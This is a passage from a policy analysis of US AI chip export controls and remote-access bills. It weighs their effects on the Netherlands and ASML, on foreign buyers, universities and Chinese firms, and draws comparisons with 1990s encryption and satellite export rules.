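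The Dutch share is likely to be modest. The Netherlands is planning a public AI computing centre in Groningen for about €200 million, which would buy fewer than 5,000 chips even if all of it were spent on them. The country was in the top group under the Diffusion rule and is not one of the five that BIS singled out in November. A Dutch data centre would need a licence only for large rentals to Chinese companies. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could choose a lighter location check for it than for one in Malaysia. Considering chips alone, the Netherlands could end up slightly better off.

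### The MATCH Act and the Dutch machines

The Netherlands has much more to lose over chipmaking equipment. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment itself. The bill matters most to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chips, but Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan could also lose business.

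IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Servicing is a large part of the dispute because Chinese factories already have many of ASML's older machines and need help to keep them running. The version of the act in the defence bill is softer but still presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese chip factories, according to Techkoll's summary of a South China Morning Post report.

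IO+ reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill. The bill's text was already public by then. The Dutch government has limited exports of some older machines since 2023, so it objects mainly to the United States making the decision for it. Threatening to put an ally's companies under American control may get results quickly, but it also makes the ally less willing to cooperate on the location checks and customer records that the chip measures need.

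### Do checks open markets or drive buyers away?

Supporters of location checks argue that the checks would let Washington approve chip sales to more countries. Suppose officials expect one in twenty orders from a group of Malaysian buyers to end up in China, but will accept no more than one in fifty. They would then refuse every order. A check that prevented four-fifths of the diversions would cut the risk to one in a hundred, and every buyer in the group could get a licence.

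The United States has tied chip access to security before. The Diffusion rule offered large clusters of chips to places that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Gulf licences and the European statement also linked access to security. But under the Chip Security Act, passing the checks would not entitle a buyer to a licence.

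Malaysia's experience is discouraging. Sixteen months after it began requiring permits for chips leaving the country, BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences. The permits, like location checks, could not stop the rentals of computing power that worried Washington. The case for such controls is more convincing for a country such as Poland, where Washington has less reason to worry about Chinese customers renting it.

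Opponents answer that tracking and the risk of losing a licence will push buyers to Chinese suppliers. A foreign operator that spends $400 million on Nvidia chips has to consider whether Washington will let it buy replacements in three years, and whether it will lose half its customers to a new rule. The timing of the November rule must have added to that worry, because BIS issued it as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) points out that Trump often takes action on technology before such meetings, so a lender in Kuala Lumpur could reasonably wonder whether the rule would last.

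There are only a few purchase decisions to set against this argument:

- In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day.
- In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of older Ascend chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had closed no deals.
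- Humain's chief executive has said that it will not buy Huawei equipment.
- Malaysia's planned second system would use Chinese technology.

On this evidence, buyers prefer American chips when they can get them. Some of that preference comes from American pressure, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US rules. Supply matters at least as much. If the 500,000 chips a year discussed for the Emirates were B200s, their combined TPP would be 18 billion, more than twice that of Huawei's planned 2026 output of its main chip.

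The Malaysian plan is the only one of the four that supports the opponents' case, and even there the American pressure Bloomberg described was about a place for American companies, not tracking. No country had yet had to choose its chips under a compulsory American location check, so these decisions are much better evidence of how attractive the two suppliers are than of the checks' effect. In Malaysia, the Megaspeed scandal, the new rule and the blacklisting all came within about two weeks, so it is impossible to say how much business was lost because of each.

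These countries are also unusual. Washington suspects Malaysia and Singapore of being routes to China, the Gulf states are exceptionally rich, and the Netherlands has ASML. Their experience shows that lenders can react to an expected rule within days and that a government may hedge between suppliers, but it is weak evidence of how a buyer in Vietnam or Brazil, with less money and no such bargaining power, would act. The opponents' argument would be stronger if Huawei had chips to spare for export, because buyers could then leave Nvidia without giving up their plans.

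## Do restrictions move research abroad?

Opponents of the bills also argue that restrictions will drive AI research out of the United States. This can mean any of four things, each with a different cause.

| Claim | How it would happen | Measure most likely to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| American companies build data centres abroad | They look for sites where fewer US rules apply, or use an exemption that makes foreign sites easier | A customer check that applied only in the United States; the AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption for trusted US operators |
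| Foreign customers leave American cloud companies | They fear losing access or having to reveal too much about themselves | The House remote access bill, H.R. 2683 |
| Researchers leave | Foreign staff and students can't use the computers they need | H.R. 2683, if Commerce applied it to individuals |
| Chinese companies move staff or headquarters to third countries | They go where the chips are, or try to stop counting as Chinese | The AI OVERWATCH Act and the existing limits on sales to China |

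The Chip Security Act is unlikely to cause any of these moves. Its checks apply only to exported chips, so they slightly favor sites in the United States over sites abroad.

### Encryption in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but their export versions usually had short keys, often of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 university computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign customers that needed secure encryption, such as banks, therefore had good reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

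The government offered looser export rules for products with "key recovery", which keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies didn't want to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions, so the export rules also influenced what Americans could buy. Companies complained that the policy cost them market share and helped foreign rivals. *Encryption Export Controls*, also from the Service, describes how the government gave way in stages. It moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, relaxed the limits on 56-bit products in 1998, and announced in September 1999 that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review.

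By then, many encryption products came from outside the United States. Balenson, Metivier-Carreiro and colleagues (1999) counted 805 from 35 foreign countries and found that development was spreading to more countries. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey. The survey counted products instead of sales, so it can't show how much market share American companies lost. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls.

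At least one American company put development abroad. In January 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption worldwide. US rules restricted the technical help that Americans could give foreign developers, so RSA hired two Australians who had already written a widely used encryption library.

Foreign development of encryption continued after the controls ended. A 2016 survey by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and colleagues found 865 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States. The controls may have helped foreign developers become established, but much of this growth would probably have happened anyway as the internet spread.

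The encryption case is good evidence that export rules can move some development work abroad, but it is a poor guide to AI training. A few programmers with ordinary computers could write strong encryption, and US rules did not cover the result if no American had contributed. An AI laboratory that moved from California to Malaysia would still need Nvidia's chips, which stay under US jurisdiction wherever they are used.

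### Satellites after 1999

Congress tightened export rules on commercial satellites through an annual defence bill in 1998, two years after the government had loosened them. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* describes how the government moved commercial satellites in 1996 from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons, to the Commerce Department. The move reduced manufacturers' paperwork and made it easier for them to work with foreign nationals. Investigators later accused American companies of helping Chinese engineers analyse failed rocket launches. In 1998 Congress put all satellites and their parts back under ITAR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The State Department took over licensing in March 1999, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Oversight of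 Satellite Export Controls* (2000).

Via Satellite (2000) reported that American manufacturers' share of satellite contracts fell to 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, cites a CSIS estimate that the American share of space commerce fell from about 70 per cent to less than 30 per cent by 2008. The two figures measure different things, so they don't form a single series. Operators order only a few dozen large communications satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change a seven-month share substantially.

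Chinese buyers reacted most clearly. According to The Space Review, they had bought no satellites subject to US export rules since the change and had instead placed more than six orders with European and Israeli suppliers. The Space Review puts the loss to the US economy at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. China also developed its own satellite design, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

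The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, estimated a much larger total loss of $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009 and about 9,000 jobs a year. On these figures, lost Chinese orders were only 7 to 14 per cent of the total, so most of the estimated loss must have come from customers elsewhere or from causes other than the export rules.

Several factors besides export rules also reduced American satellite sales. Worldwide revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, so American companies would have lost sales even with a constant share. Lauren Airey of the National Association of Manufacturers, whose members wanted looser rules, conceded in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that new technology and swings in demand made the damage hard to measure. Government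 finance also mattered. Issue Number One, a student journalism site, quotes a view that French loan guarantees were a primary reason Iridium chose the French-based Thales Alenia over Lockheed Martin for its new satellites. Iridium is an American company, so the export rules that kept Chinese operators from buying American satellites are unlikely to explain its choice.

American satellite makers probably lost substantial business because of the rules, though less than the fall in market share suggests. Most of them stayed where they were. The satellite case is therefore much stronger evidence that restrictions drive away foreign customers than that they cause American companies or researchers to leave.

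### Where American companies build

Chip controls tend to keep computing power in the United States, because the rules on licences, re-exports and large rentals apply only to chips that leave the country. The AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption for trusted US operators would make foreign sites easier to equip. But a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, so one with 600,000 chips there could place at most 600,000 equally powerful chips abroad. BIS's November rule already favours American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries it singles out. These provisions could lead an American company to build a foreign data centre that a local company would otherwise have built, but they give it little reason to close a data centre in the United States.

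The reasons companies give for their choices are mostly about electricity, land and tax. In a 2025 survey by Bloom Energy, 84 per cent of people who make decisions about data centres put the availability of power among their top three considerations. Bloom sells on-site power equipment, so it had an interest in that answer, but companies' choices fit it:

- When OpenAI announced a Norwegian site in July 2025, it cited cheap hydropower and a cool climate.
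- Louisiana exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax in 2024, and Meta announced a $10 billion site there that December. The local utility planned new gas plants to supply it.
- Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, which sent developers across the border to Johor, in Malaysia, before the first AI chip controls existed.

Companies might not admit to choosing a site to avoid export rules, so their stated reasons aren't conclusive, but they also appear to be building mostly in the United States. Microsoft said in January 2025 that more than half of the $80 billion it planned to spend on AI data centres that financial year would go there. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters, about three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States, although the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

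This evidence contradicts the claim that chip controls push American companies to build abroad. But a rule that made providers check their customers only when the chips were in the United States could push them abroad, because a company with many foreign customers would have a reason to serve them from somewhere like Frankfurt. Both remote access bills avoid this problem by also covering American chips in foreign data centres.

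### Foreign customers of American clouds

The satellite case makes it plausible that foreign customers would leave American cloud companies, because buyers who feared American licensing found other suppliers. European satellite makers could replace American parts, and Thales Alenia sold satellites advertised as "ITAR-free". Cloud customers would find American rules harder to avoid, because a European cloud company that wants the best AI chips has to buy them from Nvidia or another American designer. H.R. 2683 would cover remote use of those chips no matter who owned the data center, so a German carmaker would gain no legal protection by moving from Microsoft to a German provider with the same hardware. It might still feel safer with a company that the US government could not pressure directly.

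Market data show no general move away from US cloud providers so far. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, reported in July 2025 that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and then stayed flat. These figures cover all cloud services, so a change among the much smaller group of customers that rents AI chips might not show up in them. They also predate BIS's November 2026 rule.

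Some public bodies have begun to leave American software suppliers. In autumn 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative after the United States imposed sanctions on court officials. The cause was sanctions rather than export controls on chips, but a broad remote access law could create the same worry about losing access.

For customers outside China, the claim is plausible but unmeasured. S. 3519, the Senate bill, would produce some evidence. It would require Commerce to tell Congress how any planned rule might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies, and to publish a report within a year on matters including customers' privacy and the cost of compliance. The power to control remote access would expire after ten years. H.R. 2683 does not require the public report and has no expiry date.

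### Researchers and laboratories

US controls on AI chips can't have caused the fall in America's share of leading AI researchers between 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo, the research arm of the Paulson Institute, tracked these researchers through papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. American institutions employed 59 per cent of them in 2019 and 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Papers for the 2022 conference were due in May, five months before BIS published its first AI chip controls. Much of the change came from the growing number of researchers whom China trained and employed itself, which can lower the American share even if nobody leaves.

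The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. That period includes three years of chip controls, so a large exodus of established researchers seems unlikely. The study couldn't show whether younger people had decided not to come to the United States.

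Researchers who think about leaving the United States tend to give reasons other than these restrictions. About three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 people who answered a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature* said they were considering leaving because of the Trump administration's disruption of science. The poll covered all scientific fields, and angry people had more reason to answer it. Visa policy is a more direct obstacle, especially since September 2025, when the government put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use.

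The best-known moves by laboratories have been out of China. In May 2024 Microsoft asked 700 to 800 of its cloud and AI staff in China to consider transferring to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. Amazon closed its AI laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025, and one of its scientists blamed tensions between the United States and China. American restrictions may have contributed to both decisions, and some of Microsoft's staff may have moved to the United States.

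Controls on people could have a different effect from controls on chips. MacroPolo found that about 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many have presumably since become permanent residents or citizens, but the rest would be foreign persons under H.R. 2683. The commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic, which IAPS describes as requiring a licence for foreign nationals worldwide, shows that officials are prepared to write controls this broadly. On its face, the letter could apply to foreign staff in California. If Commerce used a remote access law in the same way, some researchers would probably leave, but no one has measured how many. The claim that restrictions move research abroad is plausible for controls of this kind, but has little support for the chip controls adopted so far.

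### What universities can share

Universities already have to follow export rules when they work with foreign staff and students. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Latham & Watkins explains that BIS uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not cover green-card holders, and H.R. 2683 would not either.

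"Technology" here means information needed to develop or make a controlled item, such as the detailed design of an advanced chip. Ordinary courses are exempt, and so are results of basic research that the university is free to publish. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore train a model on the campus cluster and publish the method without a licence, but would probably need one to see a chip company's confidential designs. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, points out that remote access to controlled technology can already be an export. A colleague in Beijing receives controlled technology by opening those designs on an American server, but not by only running a program on the server's processors.

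H.R. 2683 would let Commerce control the second colleague's access too. The bill's text in the Congressional Record has no exemption for universities or published research. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out that the bill covers software as well as chips. Commerce could therefore also apply it to chip-design software on a university server.

The Senate bill is much narrower because it covers only access from outside the United States, a limit that the IAPS summary leaves out. It would not apply to the student while working on campus, but it could apply if the student logged in from home in Shanghai over the summer.

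| User of a cluster at an American university | Rules in force | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student on campus, logging in from a library | No licence for computing time | Commerce could require one | Not covered |
| The same student, logging in from Shanghai | No licence for computing time | Commerce could require one | Could be covered, if the cluster counts as cloud infrastructure |
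| French citizen in Paris, at a French university | No licence for computing time | Commerce could require one | Not covered |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | No licence for computing time | Not a foreign person | Not covered while in the United States |

The Senate bill also makes it harder for the commerce secretary to find a serious risk, because the use must have "demonstrated" such a risk, while the House bill requires only that the risk be possible.

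Universities have some of the staff they would need to comply. The Association of American Universities (AAU) says its members have export control officers and use software to screen visitors and suppliers against lists of restricted parties. Checking where each user of a cluster logs in from, or who owns a partner company, would be much more work. In 2025 AAU and two other university associations raised concerns with BIS about its rule on affiliates of listed companies, which would have made ownership checks more important. One of them, a council of research institutions called COGR, had told BIS in comments on an earlier technology rule that international collaboration needed protection.

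The satellite rules show that a licence requirement can stop university work without moving it abroad. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that Stanford dropped plans to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket after the State Department insisted on an export licence. A professor with a small grant may drop a foreign partner from a project rather than apply for a licence. Migration data would not show this, even though research could still suffer.

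### Chinese companies in third countries

There is much better evidence that controls move Chinese companies' work to third countries. Training in Southeast Asia increased after the H20 ban of April 2025, and engineers carried hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia, both of which fit this claim. Freshfields attributes the growth in renting out AI chips from less restricted countries to the gap between the rules on sales and those on remote use.

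IAPS gives an idea of the scale. Drawing on reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, it calculates that this would raise China's total computing power for AI by about 60 per cent. The rest of the total would then be

670,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.1 million H100s,

so rented chips would provide a little over a third of everything Chinese developers could use. The result depends on the reports being right and on how many smuggled and Chinese-made chips the total includes. Even half that amount would be a large movement of computing work out of China, though most of the engineers can stay at home and log in.

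Companies move their headquarters abroad less often than their computing work, and those moves are harder to attribute to restrictions. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off much of its staff in China. It had also taken American investment, which the US Treasury was examining under separate rules, so access to chips was at most one of its reasons. HeyGen, an AI video company that began in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles. There is good evidence that restrictions move computing work abroad, but the evidence for headquarters is limited to individual cases.

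The new rules could lead more companies to leave China. S. 3519 and BIS's limit on large rentals both have an ultimate-parent test, so a Chinese company can't avoid either by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, but it might by moving the parent out of China. A start-up that needs several thousand chips could find that worthwhile. If it moved to the United States, it would also qualify for the November rule's exemption for American companies. Registering an office abroad probably would not be enough if the founders and engineers stayed in Beijing. Companies that move only some of their managers will be harder to classify, and their treatment will depend on how BIS decides where a company is run.
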